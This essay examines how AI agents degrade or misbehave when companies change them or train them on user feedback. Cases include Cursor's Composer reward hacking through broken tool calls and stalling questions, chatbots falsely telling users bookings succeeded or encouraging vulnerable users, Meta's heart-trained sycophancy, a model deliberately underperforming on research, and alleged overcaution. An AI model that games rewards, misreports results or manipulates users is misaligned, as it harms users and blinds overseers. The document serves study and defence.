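Anthropic's coding agent got worse in the spring of 2026 for three separate reasons. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on April 23, traces all three to the software around the model.

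| Start | What Anthropic changed | What users noticed | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | It lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | It began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn | Claude forgot things, repeated itself, chose odd tools and used up limits faster | April 10 |
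| April 16 | It told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls, and generally at most 100 in final replies | The quality of code fell | April 20 |

The changes affected different users at different times, and two of them overlapped for almost two weeks. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

The first change was itself a response to feedback. After Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, some users complained that it thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens (the units of text that count towards usage limits). In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent, so the company made it the default for everyone and announced the change in a pop-up. But users who were happy with high effort had no reason to write in until the default changed.

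Anthropic then made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied with it, or they may just not have changed the default, as many people never do. Anthropic eventually reversed the decision in response to more complaints. Several users later suggested a narrower fix, which was to show that the model was still working. That would have fixed the frozen screen, but not the long waits or the token use.

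The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude used to read widely before editing code but had begun editing straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that her automatic check for Claude giving up early, dodging responsibility or asking for needless permission found no cases up to early March, then about ten a day.

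Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in early April on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He argued that her data was partly misleading, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning from saved transcripts without reducing it. He also named two changes that could have reduced the reasoning: the medium effort default, and a February update that let the model decide how long to think. Users who wanted more thinking could raise the effort setting.

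That advice couldn't help with the deletion bug, which Anthropic had not yet fixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, who had set effort to the maximum and still found Claude sloppy and repetitive for two weeks. A complaint like this is especially useful to an engineer because a lower default effort setting can't explain it. Laurenzo also found that the decline began in late February, before any of the three changes, so Anthropic's account may not explain everything she saw.

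### Why Anthropic didn't reproduce the faults

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Individual impressions of an agent's quality are unreliable. In Hacker News' *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a discussion of Anthropic's account, one user described giving Claude nearly the same request several times with the same settings and getting plans that ranged from beautiful to useless.

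The deletion bug was the hardest to find. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can see why it made each edit. The bug removed more of that reasoning with every turn, but only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test missed it. Many staff were also using different builds from the public, and one internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

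These idle sessions were routine for some customers, although Anthropic called them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 of them open on his computer. He estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test that starts every task in a fresh session would not have triggered the bug.

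The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. On a test of 200 tasks, a drop of three percentage points is six tasks, which is easy to mistake for chance.

With the first change, by contrast, Anthropic had measured a small loss of intelligence in testing and decided that the extra speed was worth it. The reaction may have been strong because an average over many tasks hid a larger loss on the difficult ones, which heavy users like Laurenzo care about most.

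Anthropic promised several changes:

- More staff will use the exact public build.
- Every change to the standing instructions will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and Anthropic will keep testing the effect of individual lines.
- Changes that might reduce intelligence will get longer trials, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.
- Its automated code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 this context, it found the deletion bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

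These are reasonable, but the list leaves out the most obvious test, which is to resume a session after a long pause and check that Claude still has access to its earlier reasoning. Using the public build wouldn't reliably have exposed the bug either, because the display change hid it there too.

### Criticism of Anthropic's response

Many users were angrier about the response than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then said that it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Several users said they felt "gaslit", and some cancelled their subscriptions. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. Anthropic's figure of a 3% drop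 came from one test of the word limits, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Other critics focused on the delay. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, points out that the full account appeared about seven weeks after the first change. He argues that developers need to hear that a company is investigating, even before it knows the cause. This is the strongest criticism, because Anthropic says it was already investigating in early March. A short notice then would have spared users from searching for the fault in their own code and prompts.

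Some users suspected that Anthropic's real aim had been to save computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models, though it acknowledged to Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure. Outsiders can't settle the question, because less thinking saves both the user's time and the company's computing power.

One Hacker News user observed that two of the three changes were deliberate, and that better code review can't prevent bad decisions. Another asked why the extra quality checks Anthropic promised in September 2025, after three earlier bugs, hadn't caught these problems. Others found the account clear and honest. It is more useful to outsiders than most such accounts because it gives dates, causes and the exact wording of the harmful instruction.

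### Complaints of sabotage in November 2026

Later that year, users accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning research. They had some reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic had designed an earlier model, Fable 5, to become less effective at some of this work without telling the user. Anthropic reversed that policy after criticism (Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*).

*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports the claims of Pietro Schirano, a developer who began sending his research tasks to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research while people are using the model. But it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. The complaints could reflect weaker skills, excessive caution or an agent that makes too many decisions for itself,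 and each would need a different fix.

Breunig found only screenshots and anecdotes, with no full traces or repeatable experiments. Some users had asked Claude to explain itself and received an apology, which is weak evidence because models almost always apologise to an angry user, even after a good decision. An agent's explanation can suggest where to look in the trace, but it can't establish the cause.

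His own case shows a better approach. Claude kept changing several variables between experiments without telling him, often because of an offhand remark. His written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. He had also seen similar behaviour in models from other companies, so a plot by Anthropic was unlikely to be the cause. One person's experience can't explain everyone's complaints, but other users could also check whether instructions fix the problem and whether other companies' models behave similarly.

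Breunig also suspects that AI companies' engineers rarely see this fault, because their habits help shape what the model does by default. If he is right, a company should try to reproduce such complaints using the user's exact wording, including the vague parts.

### Searching for failures that nobody reported

OpenAI has used AI models to search past conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, so that it could find failures without waiting for reports. Sheahan calls these models judges. For each mistake by ChatGPT that might explain the change, the judges quote their evidence, describe the effect on the user and score the severity from 0 (no problem) to 7. They then group the problems by theme.

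One user felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where it had been centred. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently described a different earthquake. When the user questioned this, it insisted that there had been no recent earthquake in the area. In another case, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours, growing more frustrated, before ChatGPT admitted that it couldn't do the work. A judge could recognise this failure by comparing ChatGPT's earlier promises with its later admission.

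OpenAI tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and red-teaming, and compared their severity scores with those of human experts. It also calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that contain a real problem) and recall (the share of real problems that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5 did better than the older o3 on both measures, and o3 did better than o1. The judges also noticed known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o, which suggests that their judgments reflected real differences.

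However, problems were more common in the test than in ordinary use, which makes the judge's precision look higher than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a judge catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. If half the conversations in a test contain a problem, about 95% of its flags will be correct. If only 1% contain a problem, as might happen in ordinary use, about 15% of its flags will be correct.

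The method's main weakness is that it misses failures that leave the user content. OpenAI found that ChatGPT is roughly twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules in conversations where the mood worsens as in the rest. If the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 18% of all violations.

One of OpenAI's own examples shows that finding a problem can depend on luck. ChatGPT helped a user write increasingly desperate messages asking someone for a gift card, and the user may have been running a romance scam. The search found the conversation only because a judge mistook the distress in the messages for the user's own. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The search would probably have missed a scammer who wrote calmly.

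Agents make this weakness worse. A user who leaves an agent to work alone for an hour gives a judge few messages to infer a mood from, and a user who believes an agent's false report of success may sound happy. A company that copies OpenAI's method should therefore also give its judges a random sample of conversations in which the user seemed happy.

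## Updating the agent automatically from user reactions

OpenAI's judges search for failures, but people still decide what to do about them. A company can also let users' reactions change the agent directly, without an engineer reading each case. Either the agent writes lessons into a memory that it searches during later tasks, while the model's weights stay fixed, or the company trains the weights so that the model does more of what users liked.

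An agent's memory is easier to repair than a trained model, because an engineer can read a bad lesson and delete it. If a model was trained on bad scores, the company has to retrain it or go back to an earlier version. But a stored lesson helps only if the agent finds and follows it, whereas training changes what the model does by default.

### Storing lessons in memory

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested the memory route on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up the bank's rules in about 700 documents and changes a database. A program then checks whether the database is correct. Each agent attempted every task four times, each time in a new conversation.

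One version of the agent had no memory. A second received feedback after each conversation on whether it had succeeded. A third also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. In a real company, a customer might confirm that the problem is solved, and an expert reviewing the ticket might provide the correct actions.

The agents with memory worked as follows:

1. During a conversation, the agent searches its memory for similar situations, and checks any rules it finds before taking an important action.
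2. The conversation ends, and the agent receives the feedback.
3. The agent writes one rule saying what to do in that situation. If it knows only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but may not guess at the right answer.
4. The memory system rejects harmful or worthless rules, merges duplicates and makes the rest available in later conversations.

For the spreadsheet agent, a rule might be "When a user asks to clear the bookings of people who cancelled, empty their booking cells but keep the rows."

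| Model | Feedback | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 |

Corrections helped much more than verdicts, which are of little use if the agent never finds the right answer on its own. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without memory, it solved 22 with corrections and 5 with only verdicts.

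The improvement came when the agents repeated the same tasks. In the first round, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory, 5 with verdicts and 9 with corrections, differences that could be due to chance. By the fourth round, it solved 14 with verdicts and 23 with corrections. Late in the first round, the memory held lessons from dozens of other tasks, but these made no clear difference. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task in the test depends on its own rule. Their results are good evidence that memory helps with recurring requests, but weak evidence that it helps with new ones.

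The memory may simply have stored the answers. Tablan and colleagues argue that it did not, because the simulated customer behaved differently each time and the rules also helped another model. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read the memory that Sonnet 5 had built, and Sonnet 5's rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's memory. But both models faced the same 97 tasks, so these results show that one model can use another's rules and give little evidence of whether the rules help with unfamiliar problems.

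All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, and they ran each condition only once. More importantly, the feedback in their tests was always correct. Real users are sometimes wrong, and their wrong verdicts would become written rules.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, show how this can happen. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent remembered its past actions and the ratings they earned. It behaved safely until about round 50. Then it gave a refund in response to an unreasonable request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. By round 60, its behaviour on the test requests had abruptly become much worse.

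In a larger test, they wrote 40 histories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave the agent a new case where the shortcut was wrong. One medical agent had learned to reassure people, and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. None did so without the histories in memory. Telling the models to treat memories only as references reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the figures don't measure how often real feedback would lead agents to take harmful shortcuts. But the test shows that an agent can reward hack even when its weights are fixed. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the same problem in agents whose memories are biased towards whatever satisfied users in the past.

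If all customers' agents share one memory, a false lesson about refunds affects every customer instead of just one. A company should therefore apply lessons from a single user's reaction only to that user, and require independent confirmation before sharing them with other customers' agents.

### How Cursor trains on user behaviour

The first model Cursor trained on users' reactions was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key or reject it by continuing to work.

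Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a probability *p* of accepting a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training on this reward teaches the model to show a suggestion only when its chance of success is above that threshold. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether the model could jump to another part of the code.

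The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and mainly benefited from seeing fewer bad ones.

Cursor needs reactions to the current version of the model because of how this kind of training works. The training program estimates which change in the weights would raise the average reward:

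∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)]

θ stands for the model's weights, *s* for the state of the user's code, *a* for the model's action and *R* for the reward. ∇ log π is the change in the weights that would make that action more likely. Multiplying it by the reward makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. E is the average over the model's own actions, so old data causes trouble because the model acts differently after an update.

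Suppose a model makes long edits in half its tasks, and users dislike most of them. One update reduces long edits to a twentieth of tasks. If the company trains on the old reactions again, it will keep penalising long edits as if they were still common, and may remove the few that users liked. The old data also contains no reactions to anything the model started doing after the update.

Jackson and colleagues use a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. The editor records what users do after Composer responds, and software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into scores. Cursor uses these scores to update the model's weights, then tests the new version on sets of coding tasks, including its own CursorBench. If the new version isn't significantly worse, Cursor releases it about five hours after the cycle began, and users' reactions start the next cycle.

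Because the cycle is so short, almost all the data comes from the version that Cursor is training. But the scores are noisy, and the model improves only if each update uses a very large number of them. A company with a few hundred testers couldn't collect enough scores to use this method.

Cursor does most of its training in simulated coding environments, and it could have simulated the users too. But Jackson and colleagues point out that a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. Real users also make unclear requests and change their minds.

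Cursor's A/B test found 2.28% more edits kept, 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and 10.3% less delay. Some users may have complained less only because they waited less, which makes the first two gains harder to interpret. Cursor also gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Composer learned at least two ways to raise its reward without helping users. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by making invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail.

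To see why, suppose half of Composer's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The expected reward for a real attempt is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on an easy task and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on a hard one. In the formula above, each example moves the weights in proportion to its reward, so discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0.

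| Expected reward | Real attempt at an easy task | Real attempt at a hard task | Broken tool call on a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor discards broken calls | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Cursor counts broken calls as failures | 0.8 | −0.6 | −1 |

As long as Cursor discards broken calls, the model earns the most reward by attempting the easy tasks and making broken calls on the hard ones. Its average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but its true success rate falls from 55% to 45% because it no longer solves any hard tasks. Cursor's records would include only the easy tasks, so the recorded success rate would rise from 55% to 90%.

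Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the table, a real attempt at a hard task then gets a smaller penalty than a broken call, so training favours making the attempt. Any company that filters its training data should check whether its agent's behaviour can also determine which examples the filter removes.

The second hack was harder to spot because it resembled something Cursor wants Composer to do, which is to ask the user a question when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward never made asking too many questions score worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the editing rate, but it doesn't say exactly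 what it changed.

Both hacks exploited a reward of zero for not doing the work. For Tab, zero is a sensible score for showing nothing, because the programmer can keep typing. But a user who asks an agent to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question has lost time and still has the bug. So a company that moves from suggestions to agents has to decide how much inaction harms the user.

Long tasks cause another problem, because it is hard to tell from one reward for the whole task which step went wrong. A run may contain hundreds of tool calls, and a single bad one barely affects the final score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method. Where the model called a tool that didn't exist, Cursor inserts a short hint listing the available tools and records how the hint changes the model's choices. It then trains the model to make those choices without the hint, at that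 step only. Cursor writes these hints itself, so someone has to work out what a better step would have been, which a user's reaction rarely reveals.

### Manipulating simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user feedback could produce something worse than nuisances like Composer's hacks. They trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, through repeated rounds of conversation with simulated users. Another model rated each reply as the user might. Because of its earlier safety training, the chatbot behaved well at first in almost every setting.

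In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

In another, simulated users told the chatbot about urges, such as to take drugs or steal. At first, all the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and it learned to do so. The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way, and gave these users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else suitable advice.

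Such targeting is hard to detect by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed little change, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking, which the filter often didn't flag as harmful.

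The researchers set up simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the study shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. This limitation matters less because training produced bad behaviour even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it.

Later evidence supports the general concern, though the known effects on real users have been milder. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites a 2025 study by El and Zou, in which agents trained to compete for an audience's approval also behaved more harmfully. OpenAI's sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025 included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Meta has published the most detailed experiment with real users.

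### Meta's training on hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts as their signal partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Thumbs-up ratings had a slightly weaker link to continued use. Neither link proves that better answers made people stay, since friendly users may both give hearts and return.

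Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would get one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which discusses rewards for coding agents, notes that such a model can score any number of replies with very little compute, but warns that it reduces users' many different intentions to a fixed approximation.

Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average score from Meta's predictor had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts that users gave. But Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts. A predictor can become much less reliable once a model is trained to score well on it, because training rewards replies that the predictor overrates.

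Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on the predicted hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared the versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
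| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many of them.

The chatbot also became more cheerful and started saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since people often used a heart to end a pleasant conversation. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row, even when the user was still typing. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

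The predictor also had faults that were harder to notice. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

Han and colleagues conclude that a company can increase positive feedback while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness figures support this only for the lower weight, and even there the score fell slightly. For future work, the researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. This would be an improvement, because a reply's charm could no longer make up for being unhelpful. But a false answer could still be rewarded if it scored well on both measures.

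### Thanks for failed tasks

Meta's heavy training took place over one or two days. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studies agents that keep learning for weeks or months. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated deployments of very small models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each agent attempted 30 tasks a day. At night, a "judge" chose which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the agent trained on those.

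Most of the deployments used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy what a customer wants. In the first comparison, the simulated customers reacted plainly to the result. The table shows the average score out of 100 on 50 separate test tasks for runs with each judge.

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score after 14 days |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
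| The customer's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The agent's own opinion | 27 |
| The agent's own opinion, after reading the customer's reaction | 23 |
| Nothing: the agent didn't learn | 14 |

Agents that judged themselves improved quickly and then got worse, so a company that tested them for only a week would have seen a misleadingly good result. By day 7, those working from their own opinion alone averaged 55. In a separate set of year-long runs, agents that also read the customer's reaction peaked at 52 after about six days, fell back to their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. An agent that learned from true outcomes finished the year at 61.

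Kongsilp then tried a separate model as the judge and gave it the customer's request and reaction, but not the agent's work. The judge stayed fixed during each run, so the agent couldn't influence it. The simulated customers in this test behaved more like real people and were sometimes vague or polite about failures.

Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night. Their scores fell to 3 or lower on the first day and never recovered, while the other two agents reached 55 and 57. In one of the collapsed runs, the agent had failed to buy a pair of loafers, but the customer thanked it warmly "for trying to help me", and the judge gave this reaction full marks. Each of the three agents had learned from one to three failures like this.

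An improved judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. Four of the five agents using the improved judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth agent's score collapsed after it learned from a single polite farewell. By day 60, the other four agents' scores had also fallen, to between 9 and 22, although nearly all their lessons were correct. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 for agents given the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this shortage caused the decline.

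The final experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the simulated customer can't see the company's database. When one customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The judge correctly classified the customer as satisfied. Overall, 80% of the attempts the judge accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the agent. Over 30 days, the larger agents' success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

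However, false thanks can't explain the whole decline, because agents that learned only from true successes also got worse on this test, from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of their lessons came from airline tasks, which were easier for them, and their performance on other tasks fell. With three runs of each kind, the overall gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance, though the gap on airline tasks was much clearer (2% compared with 35%).

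These results may not carry over to commercial agents. On WebShop, the agents mainly learned to complete a purchase at all. Those that learned from true outcomes went from doing so in 19% of test tasks to 99%. "Collapse" meant that agents stopped buying. A large model that can already shop has less to gain and would probably be harder to break with a few bad examples. Larger models may also judge their own work better. All the customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the ones in the shop himself, including how often they were polite about failures. He also built the improved judge after seeing the earlier one fail on those customers. On WebShop, the agents that learned from true outcomes didn't get second attempts at failed tasks, but the others did, so the comparison between judges isn't entirely fair.

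The number of examples matters too. Kongsilp's agents with a separate judge had at most six lessons on the first night, so one mistake could dominate their training. Cursor uses far more reactions in each update, so a few misplaced thanks would hardly matter. But a larger sample doesn't remove a consistent bias. If most customers thank an agent for bookings it never made, the agent will learn the same wrong lesson, with less noise, from a million reactions as from a hundred.

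### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real users gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that it also makes hacks easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that hacks the reward just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work, so they object, and each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacks occur because the reward doesn't fully capture what users want.

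Cursor's cases only partly support the argument. A programmer can easily see that Composer asked a question instead of editing the code, but Cursor says it found the drop in edits through monitoring, and it doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls. Monitoring can also expose hacks without any users. During simulated training, Cursor's automated monitoring tools found that Composer 2.5 had recovered a deleted piece of code from a leftover cache file instead of working it out.

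Users may also see a hack and like it. Meta's users could read every "bye", but the version that said it most often got the most hearts. The researchers recognised the problem by reading the replies. User reactions therefore discourage a hack only if users see it and dislike it, and the company records that dislike in a form that lowers the reward.

The argument fails when users can't see the outcome. The simulated customers who thanked the agent for cancelling flights that it hadn't cancelled gave the company no bug report. Programmers are better placed because they can run the code, but they may not notice a security hole or an error that appears only with unusual data. Cursor would count such code as a success as long as it stayed in the project. The problem is probably worse for people who can't program. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) notes that non-experts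 find it hard to compare or rate finished software, and instead trains an agent on feedback about smaller decisions.

A simple calculation shows how much checking the argument requires. Suppose an agent has failed and can either admit it or claim success. Users who hear an admission are annoyed, which costs the agent 0.5. A claim of success earns 1 if the user believes it and loses 1 if the user catches the error before reacting. If users catch a share *v* of the false claims, the expected reward for a false claim is:

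(1 − *v*) − *v* = 1 − 2*v*

This is better than the −0.5 for an admission whenever users catch fewer than 75% of false claims (*v* < 75%), so training will then favour making them. In the earlier web agent example, users noticed only 10% of wrongly copied figures, which would give a false claim an expected reward of 0.8. Making the penalty for a caught claim five times larger would reduce this to 0.4, still well above −0.5. Training only on complaints wouldn't solve the problem either, because the expected reward would be −0.1 for a false claim and still −0.5 for an admission.

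Fast training makes this worse. Composer's users respond within about an hour of an edit, which is soon enough for a five-hour training cycle. But by the time someone discovers an error a week later, Cursor has replaced the model many times. Because Cursor needs reactions to the current version, it tends to rely on early ones, which users often give before they have checked the work.

Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as Composer takes on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This is plausible for a program that either runs or doesn't. But a 40-page report or a large spreadsheet gives the user more to check than a single edit does, and its errors are easier to miss.

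Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do as well as what they say, since a user who politely thanks the agent may later return the product or cancel the booking. These signals are useful but slow, and they still depend on the user noticing the fault. Where possible, the company should check the outcome itself. In the conference organiser's case, a program could compare the spreadsheet before and after her request, find that 23 rows had vanished, and give the run a low score however warmly she had thanked the agent. An agent that reported the deletion should score higher than one that hid it. If the company can't check the outcome, it shouldn't train on thanks and complaints.

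## Testing a changed agent before wider release

A change that fixes one failure can cause another, whether an engineer edited the agent's instructions or a program retrained its weights. The company therefore has to test the new version before releasing it to everyone. It makes sense to start with checks that don't involve customers, so that most bad versions never reach them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
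|---|---|---|
| 1. The original failing case | A repair that doesn't work | Damage to anything else |
| 2. A broad regression suite | New failures on tasks the company has thought of | Anything without a test |
| 3. Hands-on trials by experts | Odd behaviour that nobody thought to score | Rare failures, and problems that only ordinary users have |
| 4. A small A/B test | Changes in how real users react | Rare or late harm, and harm that users enjoy |
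| 5. Gradual rollout, with a way back | Failures that depend on unusual accounts or heavy use | Harm that surfaces after the rollout ends |

### What each check involves

If engineers rerun the original failing cases only on the new version, the repair can look better than it is. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI tests new models on real conversations in which users had flagged a false statement, which gives any new model a small advantage. Suppose the spreadsheet agent deletes rows in 20% of ambiguous requests, more or less at random, and the company collects 100 runs in which it did so. Rerunning those requests on the same agent would be expected to produce only about 20 deletions. A team that compared 20 with the original 100 would think it had removed most of the problem, even though it had changed nothing.

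A regression suite contains tasks that earlier versions handled well, plus every failure the company has fixed. Replaying past work is a good way to build one. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tested the model in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and it produced about half as many serious warning signs as its predecessor. Engineers should compare results for each type of task as well as the average. If an AI judge scores the results, engineers should separately check whether the original complaint has been fixed, because AI judges can miss real repairs.

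Experts then use the agent freely. They can notice that it has become pushy or careless even if no test measures either, but they can't read many runs. A team that reads 300 runs has only a 26% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

In an A/B test, the company should assign each user to one version for the whole test, because it can't measure a version's effects over time on users who switch between versions. It should also publish or at least record the sample size, which Cursor left out when it reported gains of 2–3% from its test.

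Finally, the company can release the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, and stop if errors or complaints pass a limit it set beforehand. After Claude Code's decline, Anthropic promised to roll out risky changes gradually. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in June 2025 the company withdrew an update meant to improve the length of o4-mini's answers within a week of releasing it, because automated monitoring tools had detected more content flags.

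Reverting an update is harder with an agent than with a chatbot. Restoring the old version of the spreadsheet agent wouldn't bring back the rows that the new version had deleted, or remove the notes it had saved in memory. Before the rollout starts, the company needs a way to undo the new version's actions, or at least to list the accounts they affected.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran most of these checks on an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model, and still released a version that it had to withdraw within days. ChatGPT was mainly a chatbot, but a company would test an agent in much the same way. Few companies have described a failure in as much detail as OpenAI did.

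OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it. This update was meant to improve ChatGPT's use of user feedback, memory and recent data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

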